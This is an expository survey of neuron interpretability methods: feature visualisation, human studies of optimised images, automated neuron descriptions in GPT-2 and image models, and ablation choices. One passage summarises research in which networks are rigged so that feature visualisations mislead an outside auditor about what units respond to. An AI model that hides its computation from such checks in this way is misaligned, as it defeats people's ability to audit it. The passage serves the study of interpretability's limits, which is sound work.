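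Geva and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to military contexts and to text ending in "base" or "bases". If a search for text that activates this neuron started from "the committee met at the old school", swapping "school" for "base" should raise the activation, and swapping "committee" for "soldiers" may raise it further. If nothing keeps the text readable, later swaps may produce a string that nobody would write, the textual counterpart of speckle. A natural solution is to penalise text to which the language model itself assigns low probability. But even a fluent result such as "the soldiers met at the old base" would combine the two patterns in one sentence, so it would not show that either can activate the neuron on its own.

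### More than one peak

Image neurons raise the same difficulty. A neuron may be multifaceted, meaning that it responds to several very different-looking forms of one kind of thing, and a single optimised image shows only one of them. One remedy is to optimise a set of images with a diversity term, which favours images that differ from each other while all activating the neuron. *Feature Visualization* used this method on one neuron in layer mixed5a of InceptionV1 and obtained several types of ball. Another approach, from 2016, starts separate searches from different dataset examples.

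Unit 143 in layer mixed4a shows how much the diversity term can change an interpretation. The image optimised without it has eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, including a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The diversity term can also mislead, because pushing the images to differ sometimes adds unrelated details, including eyes.

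Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, tested whether a neuron's peaks are connected. They studied 60 units in each of six layers of a ResNet50 image classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. For each unit, they found a peak image and chose a lower activation level, then searched for images at that level that looked as different from the peak image as possible. Some searches began at the peak and others at random points.

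If all the images at a given level formed one connected region, searches starting at the peak and searches starting at random points should get equally far from the peak. The random starts got further in every layer. In the middle layers they got about 1.5 times as far on average, and the ratio was larger for units in later layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that the units have several separate peaks, which are most isolated in the later layers. They assume that a search starting at the peak can explore its whole region, but some of these searches may have got stuck, which would explain part of the difference.

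### Running the neuron in reverse

The curve researchers cited optimised images as evidence that curves cause curve neurons to fire, since "running it in reverse" produces a curve. As a set of premises, the argument goes:

1. The search changes only the input, and the network stays as it was.
2. The neuron's activation rises.
3. The feature that a person sees in the finished image is what raised it.
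4. The same feature makes the neuron fire on ordinary inputs.

The first two premises are true of any successful search. They establish that the difference between the starting noise and the finished image caused the rise in activation. However, the difference covers every pixel, and a person who labels the image "curve" has picked out one part of that difference.

That choice is the weak point of the third premise. The first image for unit 143 clearly showed eyes, but the neuron could activate without them. Some visible features may come from the penalty or the generator, and some of the activation may come from unnoticed faint patterns. To check, a researcher has to vary the suspected feature on its own, as the curve researchers did with their drawings. For curve neurons, those drawings provide most of the support for the third premise.

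Varying the feature in isolation does not show whether the fourth premise is true, because a feature may activate the neuron in strange images but contribute little to its activation in photographs. If the premise is true, people who have seen the optimised images should be able to predict how the neuron responds to photographs, and researchers have tested whether they can.

### Tests with people

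Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants nine images that strongly activated a channel in InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. These reference images were either optimised or taken from a dataset. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activation range, and had to choose the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

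The ten participants were right in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with natural images, and they answered almost four seconds faster on average with the natural ones. Without reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap in the same condition was wider, at 72% for optimised images and 91% for natural ones. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the figures were about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations did not produce significantly better results than random ones.

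These results support a weak version of the fourth premise. Participants did better than chance, so an optimised image carries information about a neuron's response to photographs. But the task was easy by design, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the neuron's responses.

The lead of natural images does not necessarily mean that they better show what causes a neuron to activate, because participants can do just as well by recognising something that accompanies the cause. If a curve neuron's top photographs show clocks, a participant can correctly choose the new photograph with a clock in it without knowing that the curve matters. Borowski and colleagues consider a related objection, that natural reference images have an unfair advantage when the test images are also natural. They reply that such explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural inputs.

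*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* describes a follow-up experiment that tested understanding of causes more directly. Participants decided which of two square patches, each covering a different part of an image, would change a unit's activation more. Knowing that clocks go with high activation doesn't help much here, because the participant has to know which part of the clock matters. If optimised images isolate causes, they should therefore help participants more than dataset examples do.

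Participants were right in 68% of trials with optimised images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of images, including dataset examples, and 60% with no images. The margins of error were three to four percentage points, so the experiment found no real advantage for optimised images over other kinds. The Brendel Group, the laboratory behind the study, says in its online summary that the first two authors scored much like the online participants, which makes lack of effort an unlikely explanation.

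Natural images had a lead over optimised images in the first experiment but not in the second. This fits the idea that part of the lead came from accompanying features, although the tasks differ in other ways. But if optimisation separates causes from correlates, optimised images should have done clearly better in the second task, and they didn't. The separation may exist in the image without being visible to viewers.

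### Networks that produce false visualisations

People may do badly because they misread good images, but the images themselves can also be wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a neuron's optimised image has nothing to do with its response to photographs. They started with two output units of InceptionV1, here called F for feathers and D for doughnuts. They then added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image produced during optimisation. Three further units combine these signals, with k a large constant:

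B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

Suppose k is 1,000 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 12 and D = 1. The classifier outputs 1, so B is 0, C is 12, and A responds to the feather exactly as F does. When a researcher optimises an image for A, the classifier outputs 0. This sets C to 0 and passes D through to A, so the gradient moves the image towards a doughnut. The classifier can easily distinguish these images from photographs, because the search begins with noise and ends with an artificial image, and neither looks like a photograph.

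Geirhos and colleagues added a copy of this circuit for every unit in the last layer. They could then make optimisation for each unit produce another unit's image, or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also did this without a classifier. To each unit in a layer of ResNet-50, they added a second signal with a threshold so high that natural images never reached it. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so during optimisation the added signal switched on and outweighed the original one. All 512 units in the layer then produced nearly the same optimised image, with no change in accuracy. This version exploits a range of very high activations that photographs never reach. Ordinary networks have this range too, and training on photographs places little direct constraint on what happens there.

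Researchers are unlikely to rig a network they are studying themselves, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the scenario may rarely be plausible. It matters more for an outside auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide. Adding dataset examples may not solve the auditor's problem because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, Nanfack and others showed in 2024 that manipulation can make natural examples misleading too.

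For ordinary networks, they propose checking whether an optimised image causes similar activations to photographs of the same class. They did this layer by layer in an unmodified InceptionV1, using the optimised image for each class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third.

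Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their result shows that optimised images put the network into unusual states, which counts against using them to trace how a network gets from pixels to "cat". It is weaker evidence against the fourth premise as a claim about one neuron. The check compares whole layers, including many neurons that may contribute little to the class in question, and optimised images lack the ordinary backgrounds that photographs of a class tend to share. The check also covers only last-layer units. A curve neuron is much closer to the pixels, and the photographs that activate it most do contain curves.

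They also prove a more general limit. For an unrestricted function, knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them cannot guarantee a better prediction on a new image than the midpoint between the two values. Two units can share these two images and still respond differently to all other images. The limit holds even for functions known to be neural networks. It fails only under strong assumptions, for example that the activation changes very slowly as the image changes.

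This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but optimised images can still be informative about the neurons that training actually produces, and the 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows that they often are. Defenders of the method have never claimed that an optimised image is enough on its own. They use it alongside dataset examples, as the curve researchers did. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend this combination, with optimised images used to explore rather than to confirm. That seems about right, because a good optimised image is a strong source of guesses, which a researcher can then test with drawings or photographs.

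### The other end of the range

Even the stimulus that excites a neuron most shows only one end of its range of responses. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) reports that many neurons in macaque V4 also have anti-preferred stimuli, images that push their firing below its normal level.

The first evidence was the shape of the response distribution. If a neuron responds weakly to most images and strongly to a few, the distribution has one long tail and a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of about 2. A distribution with tails on both sides has a skewness near 0. The median skewness for 219 V4 neurons was 0.87, compared with 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet50 and 4.43 in a late layer, measured after the ReLU.

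They then trained a network to predict each V4 neuron's responses, ran 500,000 natural images through it, and picked the ten with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest. When they showed these images to the monkey, the typical response to a preferred image exceeded 98.5% of the responses to random images, while the typical response to an anti-preferred image exceeded only 5.5%. The anti-preferred images also produced less firing than the blank grey screen that followed, so they were suppressing the neuron. Most of the anti-preferred images were as vivid and specific as the preferred ones.

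Gondur and colleagues next asked how much each end reveals about the rest of the range. They trained small networks to predict their imitation neurons' responses to random natural images. With fewer than about 5,000 training images, a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred images worked better than a random selection, while either kind alone worked worse. Images synthesised by gradient ascent and descent worked poorly, probably because they were too unnatural and too similar to one another. This is recent evidence against a strong form of the fourth premise, since a network, not a person, had to learn from the optimised images. But it comes from imitations of brain neurons and may not apply equally to units in image classifiers.

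For ResNet50 units after the ReLU, training on preferred natural images alone gave better predictions than training on a random selection, but adding anti-preferred images still improved the predictions substantially. If a unit detects dogs, a model trained only on the dog pictures that activate the unit most would learn small differences between breeds, but not that cats and aeroplanes don't activate it.

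People benefited less consistently. They predicted the responses of imitation V4 neurons best after seeing both the most and the least activating images, and seeing only one kind was about as useful as seeing neither. For ResNet50 units, the most activating images alone worked as well as both kinds together, but in Borowski and colleagues' experiments with InceptionV1, adding the least activating images tended to help. The least activating images may have less in common, or less that a person can recognise, in some networks than in others.

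Gondur and colleagues also offer an alternative to synthesis, a tool called ImageBeagle that searches natural images. It links each of 30 million images to its 1,000 most similar neighbours, and repeatedly moves to the neighbour with the highest or lowest response. This is gradient ascent in discrete steps, much like the search over text. After evaluating about 10,000 images, it often found one with a response close to the best in the whole set. Every image it finds is real, so the search can't produce speckle, but the images may again contain clocks when curves alone would activate the neuron.

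How much a neuron's lowest activations matter depends on its nonlinear function. A ReLU outputs zero both for an image that strongly inhibits the neuron and for one that barely fails to activate it, so later layers receive the same value in both cases. A gated neuron's negative activations do reach later layers, so a researcher also needs to search for the minimum, by maximising −a(x).

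## Generated sentences and images as tests of a description

The study of ten curve neurons took months, and a language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated part of the work by having GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL, in short phrases such as "years, specifically four-digit years". GPT-4 based each phrase on text that strongly activated the neuron, so the phrase is only a guess from dataset examples. Because the guess is in words, a generative model can turn it into new sentences or images, and researchers can check whether the neuron responds to them.

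### Scoring a description

Suppose the description is "fires on years". The researcher needs sentences that fit it, and also near misses, which resemble the fitting sentences but contain no year. With made-up activations, the results might look like this:

| Sentence | Fits? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1959 | yes | 5.2 |
| The war ended in 1945 | yes | 4.1 |
| They moved here in 1987 | yes | 3.3 |
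| The law changed in 2003 | yes | 0 |
| The museum opened in 2016 | yes | 0 |
| The warehouse holds 1987 crates | no | 2.4 |
| The repair cost $2,003 | no | 0 |
| She was born in May | no | 0 |

Three of the five sentences that fit the description make the neuron fire (60%), a share that drops when the description is too broad. Four sentences make the neuron fire, and three of those fit the description (75%). This second share drops when the description is too narrow or misses a second meaning. Here the errors suggest a better description, "four-digit numbers that begin with 19", whether or not they are years.

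The second share depends heavily on the choice of near misses. Without the sentence about crates, it would be 100%, and the description would seem to cover everything that activates the neuron.

### Three hundred descriptions of GPT-2 neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's descriptions in this way. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's measure, which put them in the top 0.6%. For each description, they had the language model GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and write a sentence around each. To find inputs that activated the neuron but didn't fit its description, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, then used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the words responsible fitted the description. They also checked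 the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the rest.

On average, 64% of the inputs that fit a neuron's description made the neuron fire, and 50% of the inputs that made it fire fit the description. Huang and colleagues combined the two percentages into an F1 score (their harmonic mean), which averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with neurons at random scored 0.00, so the real descriptions carried information about their neurons.

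They counted any activation above zero as firing, so a barely active neuron counted as much as a strongly active one. OpenAI's score was about a neuron's strongest activations. The second error rate might therefore be lower if they counted only strong activations.

OpenAI's measure could easily miss errors of the first kind. GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activations on ten passages, five containing its top activations and five chosen at random, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If 0.1% of passages contain it, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. About half of the sentences generated from the description would contain "2001".

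One neuron had been described as responding to days of the week, but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and it did not fire on weekdays that did not follow "on". Another had been described as responding to small or minor changes, but it fired about as strongly when the researchers replaced adjectives such as "negligible" with opposites such as "drastic". Antonyms explained at least 6 of the 100 failures that the researchers inspected by hand. Most of the failures involved inputs that formed a coherent group but had no clear relation to the description, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

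### Swapping a neuron's value

The sentence test shows when a neuron fires, but not whether the model uses the signal. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second test by intervening on neurons. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, then replacing its activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

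The researchers set up two such tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, locations and verbs, and used only prompts that the model completed correctly. They ranked neurons by how well OpenAI's descriptions linked them to the concept, then swapped the values of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. They counted how often the output changed as predicted across 256 pairs of prompts.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by description did about as well as neurons chosen at random. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random neurons but much worse than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept. That last group had an advantage, because the researchers chose it using activations on the test inputs. Swapping a single neuron never produced the predicted change.

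This counts against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that the neurons play no role in processing the concept, since a neuron may contribute to an untested task, or contribute too little to change the answer on its own. Huang and colleagues suspect that single neurons are the wrong unit for such questions.

### Scoring descriptions with generated images

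For image networks, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, automated the first half of the sentence test. A text-to-image model makes a set of pictures from a description, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. The main score, AUC, is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more than the photograph does:

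AUC = (pairs won by the generated picture) / (all pairs)

If two generated pictures produce activations of 5 and 2 and three photographs produce 0, 1 and 3, the generated picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A description unrelated to the neuron should score about 0.5. A second score shows how much stronger the response is. It is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

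The researchers checked the method on output neurons of four classifiers, because each one's correct description is the name of its class. Correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared three ways of describing neurons in the second-to-last layer of six networks. INVERT, which picks from the labels of a dataset, and CLIP-Dissect, which picks mainly from 20,000 common English words, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN, which writes free descriptions of a neuron's top images, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65.

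The low scores for MILAN are hard to interpret because its descriptions included "white areas" and "similar patterns", which a text-to-image model can't easily turn into a picture. Such a description may be vague, or it may be right and the generator may have failed to depict it. The same doubt applies to early layers, where the scores of all the methods fell. The check with class names doesn't resolve this doubt, because it covered only output neurons and objects that the generator could depict. For a curve neuron, images drawn by a short program are probably still a better test.

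CoSy also doesn't test a description against images of closely related concepts. If a neuron responds to all vehicles, the description "fire engine" will score well, since fire engines activate the neuron and most photographs in the control set contain no vehicle. A high score therefore shows that the description names something that activates the neuron, but not that the description is complete. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *LINE* (2026), a method in which a language model revises its descriptions over several rounds.

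### An agent that edits its own test images

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) describes MAIA, a system that can make near misses. MAIA is a vision-language model (GPT-4V) that writes and runs short programs. It usually starts by retrieving the 15 photographs that most strongly activate a neuron. It then guesses what the neuron responds to and tests the guess by writing prompts for an image generator. It can also edit an image and measure how the activation changes.

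If the photographs suggest that a neuron responds to bow ties, MAIA can generate images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties, then edit them to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt. If only the bow tie changes, a fall in activation is good evidence that the bow tie was activating the neuron. Editing can also produce images that no dataset is likely to contain, such as a horse with antelope horns.

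The researchers compared MAIA with MILAN on 100 units from each of three networks, and with human experts on a quarter of those units. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images. The researchers pooled the prompts from all three sources, and another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven that best matched each description and the seven that matched it least. Pooling makes an incomplete description easier to detect, but only if another description of the same unit includes what is missing. For example, if a unit responds to trains and dogs but one description mentions only trains, a dog prompt written from another description may end up among the seven worst matches and produce an image that strongly activates the unit.

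MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks and often about as well as the experts'. The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, including some that responded to either of two concepts and some that responded to one concept only when another was present. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%.

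MAIA worked better with both photographs and generated images than with either alone, and a stronger image generator improved its results. Its editing tool sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the picture, so the comparison was no longer controlled. Rott Shaham and colleagues also report that MAIA can show confirmation bias and draw conclusions from a few images, so it still needs human supervision. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that keeps most of MAIA's tools but can use newer language models. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA that must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

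### One neuron, several collections of text

All of these tests start from a description, which usually comes from one dataset. Neuron 221 of BERT, for instance, seemed to be about songs in one collection of sentences and about dates in another.

Generating sentences from the description doesn't solve this problem. A language model given the description "questions about the meaning of songs" would write more questions about songs. These would probably activate neuron 221 more than random sentences do, and the description would pass the test without anyone checking how the neuron responds to dates.

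Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared the ranges of each neuron's ten highest activations in each pair of collections. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other. A single collection can therefore mislead, because a clear pattern may come from sentences that activate the neuron only moderately compared with the top sentences from another collection.

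Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, but for only 7% in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. They recommend testing on several datasets, which would improve the second share in particular, because it depends on finding everything that makes the neuron fire.

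### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron has several meanings, a single description has to leave some out or become vague. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) gives each neuron five descriptions. PRISM collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by similarity of meaning, and has a language model describe what the passages that activate the neuron most strongly in each group have in common. To score a description, the researchers have a language model write ten texts that fit it, then compute the AUC by comparing the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts, as in CoSy.

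The best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85 for MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single descriptions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best averaged 0.71, compared with 0.55 for the output-centric method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

This comparison favours PRISM because it gets five attempts at describing each neuron, while the other methods get one. If five unrelated descriptions scored 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of the five would average about 0.73 by luck alone. PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.65 for GPT-2 XL and 0.52 for Llama, about the same as the other methods' single descriptions. So PRISM often finds one description that works, but the scores don't show that a typical neuron has five separate meanings, partly because PRISM always makes five groups, even for a neuron with only one or two meanings.

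*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary. One language model writes a broad description from the top passages, another splits it into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups similar conditions. A language model then rewrites a representative of each group up to five times, guided by a score. To compute the score, a simulator model uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on existing text, and these predictions are correlated with the real activations.

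NeuronScope found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting the descriptions raised their average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, to between 0.39 and 0.66. The main comparison was with NeuronScope's own descriptions before rewriting. Some improvement was to be expected, since the same kind of score guided the rewriting.

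The counts of meanings are probably too high. For one Llama neuron, the three final descriptions were the town name "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and any populated place in the world. The third includes the other two, so they aren't three separate meanings. They also differ on whether the neuron should activate on "Osaka" in a sentence that mentions no institution. Testing the neuron on a few generated sentences would show which description is right, but NeuronScope doesn't generate any. The researchers also chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so the counts may not apply to typical neurons.

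### What the generator adds

Like optimisation, a generator can add features that merely accompany the one under test. A generated fire engine will probably be red, so the description "fire engine" would score highly for a neuron that responds to red. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues found that generated images of a class activated its output neuron about as much as photographs did, or slightly more. This suggests that strange artefacts in the generated images had little effect, but it doesn't rule out a response to red, since most photographs of fire engines are red too. A better check is to edit the picture so that the engine is blue, provided the editing tool changes nothing else.

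The same thing can happen with text. If GPT-3.5 had always written "on Tuesday" and never "Tuesday is", the weekday neuron would have passed the first half of the test. Researchers can reduce the risk by asking for the same word in varied sentences, but they have to anticipate which variations matter.

A related problem is that a model that writes both the description and the test may produce the same typical examples and omit the same exceptions both times. Using a fresh copy of the model, as in the MAIA study, keeps the earlier results out of its input but doesn't change these tendencies. The model will also tend to interpret unclear wording the same way both times. Over 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues point out that "pizza and related food items" could mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both, which leaves the choice of meaning to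 whoever writes the test sentences.

When the PRISM researchers had other language models write the test texts, scores fell slightly but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. This is some evidence that the choice of model has a limited effect on the results. It supports comparisons between methods more than it supports any individual description, because different language models learn from similar text and may miss the same cases. Searching real text for whatever makes the neuron fire, as Huang and colleagues did, is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't rely on a model to generate the exceptions.

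### Useful descriptions without known effects

A description can correctly predict when a neuron fires without explaining how the neuron affects the output. One MAIA experiment comes close to testing that effect. Rott Shaham and colleagues used a classifier trained on pictures of four dog breeds, in which each breed tended to appear against a particular background. From 50 informative neurons in the last layer, MAIA selected 22 that it classified as responding to a breed whatever the background. The researchers then trained a new output layer on those 22 neurons alone. On test pictures with the backgrounds changed, this layer was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 77.9% for a layer trained on all 50 neurons and 73.1% for the original network.

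MAIA's tests had therefore picked out neurons that carried useful information about the breed. But the researchers made the new connections from those neurons to the label, so the result doesn't show how much the original network relied on those neurons.

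## What ablation puts in a neuron's place

Researchers can ablate a neuron to find out how much a network relies on it. The next layer still requires an input from that neuron, so ablation replaces its activation with another number. The choice of number can make the same neuron look crucial or irrelevant.

### Four replacement values

As before, a(x) is the neuron's activation on input x and c is the value that replaces it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main choices:

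| Ablation | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | c = 0 | What changes if the neuron is silent? |
| Mean | c = average of a(x′) over many inputs x′ | What changes if the neuron always outputs its average? |
| Resample | c = a(x′) for one random input x′ | What changes if the activation comes from an unrelated input? |
| Optimal | c = argmin of the average of L(Y(X ← x, A ← c), Y(X ← x)) | How well can the rest of the network do with the best fixed value? |

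L measures how far the ablated output is from the intact one. The four replacements use different values, but all are independent of the current input, so each removes the information the activation carried about that input.

No formula gives the optimal value, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent until the average damage stops falling. They prove that no other input-independent replacement does less damage on average than the optimal value. This is because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from each fixed value it could take, and an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it.

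Researchers also use counterfactual ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a chosen variant of the current input, such as the same sentence with different names. The variant shares most of its content with the original, so the replacement may still carry information about the input. The method therefore tests only whether the neuron carries the information that differs between the two versions.

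### One neuron, several verdicts

Suppose a neuron's activation h is 2, 4, 5 and 5 on four inputs, with a mean of 4. The network computes a score s = 2h − 6 and answers "yes" when s is positive. On an input with h = 5, the replacements give:

| Replacement | h | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | yes |
| Zero | 0 | −6 | no |
| Mean | 4 | 2 | yes |
| Resample, donor activation 2 | 2 | −2 | no |
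| Resample, donor activation 4 | 4 | 2 | yes |

A researcher who uses zero ablation will conclude that the answer depends on this neuron, and one who uses mean ablation will conclude that it doesn't. With resampling, the conclusion depends on which input supplies the replacement value.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads (the parts of an attention block), splits a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the example, the average contributes 2 × 4 = 8 to the score and the deviation contributes 2 × 1 = 2. Zero ablation removes all 10, although the 8 is the same for every input and so can't help distinguish inputs.

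Mean ablation doesn't show that the neuron is useless, either. On the input with h = 2, it raises the score from −2 to 2 and changes the correct "no" to "yes". Across the four inputs, mean ablation preserves three answers and zero ablation preserves one. If L is the squared difference between scores, the optimal value equals the mean, 4, because the score is a linear function of h. When later layers are strongly nonlinear, as they usually are, the mean and the optimal value can be far apart.

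### Changing weights and choosing positions

Researchers can also ablate a neuron by deleting weights. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then set the incoming weights of one neuron at a time to zero. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 44.5 percentage points. Their network had no biases, so deleting the incoming weights made the neuron's activation 0 on every input. A neuron with bias b would output ReLU(b) instead, so a neuron with a bias of 3 would output 3 on every input unless the researcher also deleted the bias. Deleting the outgoing weights has the same effect on later layers as zero ablation, even though the neuron still fires.

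*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares setting damaged weights to zero with setting them to the average of their weight matrix. The results were very close because the averages were tiny compared with the weights they replaced. This doesn't show that zero and mean ablation of activations are interchangeable, since a neuron's average activation can be large.

Deleting a neuron's weights affects every input and position, but a researcher can replace its activation at a single position. Because transformers compute MLP neurons token by token, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the same neuron at two tokens as two separate parts of a circuit. In "The secretaries near the cars", ablating a neuron only at "secretaries" tests whether its response to that word matters. Ablating it everywhere also removes its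 responses to the other words. In a convolutional network, the equivalent choice is between ablating one position and ablating the whole channel.

Mean ablation at every position usually needs a separate mean for each. This was a problem for Li and Janson, whose prompts differed in length. If only one prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, so ablation leaves the activation unchanged. They solved this by pooling the later positions to compute a shared mean.

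### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy, the share of correct answers before ablation minus the share after. It changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. In the example, mean ablation lowers the score from 4 to 2 without affecting accuracy on that input. Overall accuracy can also hide opposite effects. When Meyes and colleagues removed one neuron, accuracy fell by 25.4 points overall but rose by 5.7 points for the digit 5.

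The logit difference is a finer measure for language models. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. On their grammar tests, Arora and colleagues subtract the logit of the wrong verb form from that of the right one. This difference shrinks as the model's preference for the right form weakens, even if that form still has the higher logit.

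Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities at once. With p for the intact network's probabilities and q for the ablated network's, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

and it equals 0 only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that after "The secretaries near the cars", the intact network gives "have" a probability of 0.6, "has" 0.3 and all other words together 0.1. After ablation, the figures are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. "Have" is still twice as likely as "has", so the logit difference hasn't changed. Treating the other words as one outcome, the divergence is

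0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.243 + 0.122 − 0.139 = 0.226

KL divergence uses the intact network as the standard, so it needs no correct labels, but an ablation that corrects one of the network's mistakes counts as damage. Li and Janson imagine a model that works out a good answer and then adds noise that makes the answer neither better nor worse on average. The part that adds the noise is important when measured by KL divergence, but not when measured by performance on the correct labels.

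### Damage from states the network never meets

The off-distribution objection is that an ablation may create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. Training has adjusted the later layers only to combinations that real inputs produce. However the damage is measured, the output may get worse because later layers handle the new combination badly, rather than because information was lost.

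Li and Janson distinguish two effects of replacing a neuron's activation. Deletion is the loss of the information the activation carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the new value, which may make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or put the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training.

In an example of the first kind of spoofing, a model has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the sensible output is 50% for each answer, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the component's value from the other input removes the same information, but the model then gives the wrong answer with complete confidence, and the divergence is infinite.

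A small network in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate the second kind. Four neurons have activations of (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) on inputs of class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) on inputs of class B. A neuron in the next layer has incoming weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1 and no bias. Its weighted sum is never above 0 on these inputs, so it never fires. Grant and colleagues show that taking the four activations from a class B input and adding the class A average minus the class B average can make this neuron fire.

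Zero ablation can switch on the silent neuron too. The third of the four neurons always outputs 1. Setting it to 0 on the first class A input raises the silent neuron's sum from 0 to 1 and the network's score for class A from 0.25 to 1.25. The third neuron would seem important, even though its constant output carries no information about the input. Mean ablation would leave its output at 1, so the score wouldn't change.

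Whether zero is an unusual value depends on the neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no general reason to be neutral, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. For many MLP neurons with a ReLU, though, zero is the most common value, as the low share of active neurons in Geva and colleagues' model suggests. The neuron in the worked example never goes below 2, so zero is well outside its range.

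### What the other values fix

Mean ablation holds a neuron at its average output, but the neuron may never take that value. If it outputs 0 on 60% of inputs and 10 on the rest, its mean is 4. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama found neurons in the language model RoBERTa whose activations have two separate peaks. They propose peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value, 0 in the example above.

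Resampling uses only values that the neuron actually takes, if the donors are ordinary inputs. However, each value carries information about its donor, which can cause the first kind of spoofing. A single draw can also mislead, as the worked example shows, so researchers need to average over many draws.

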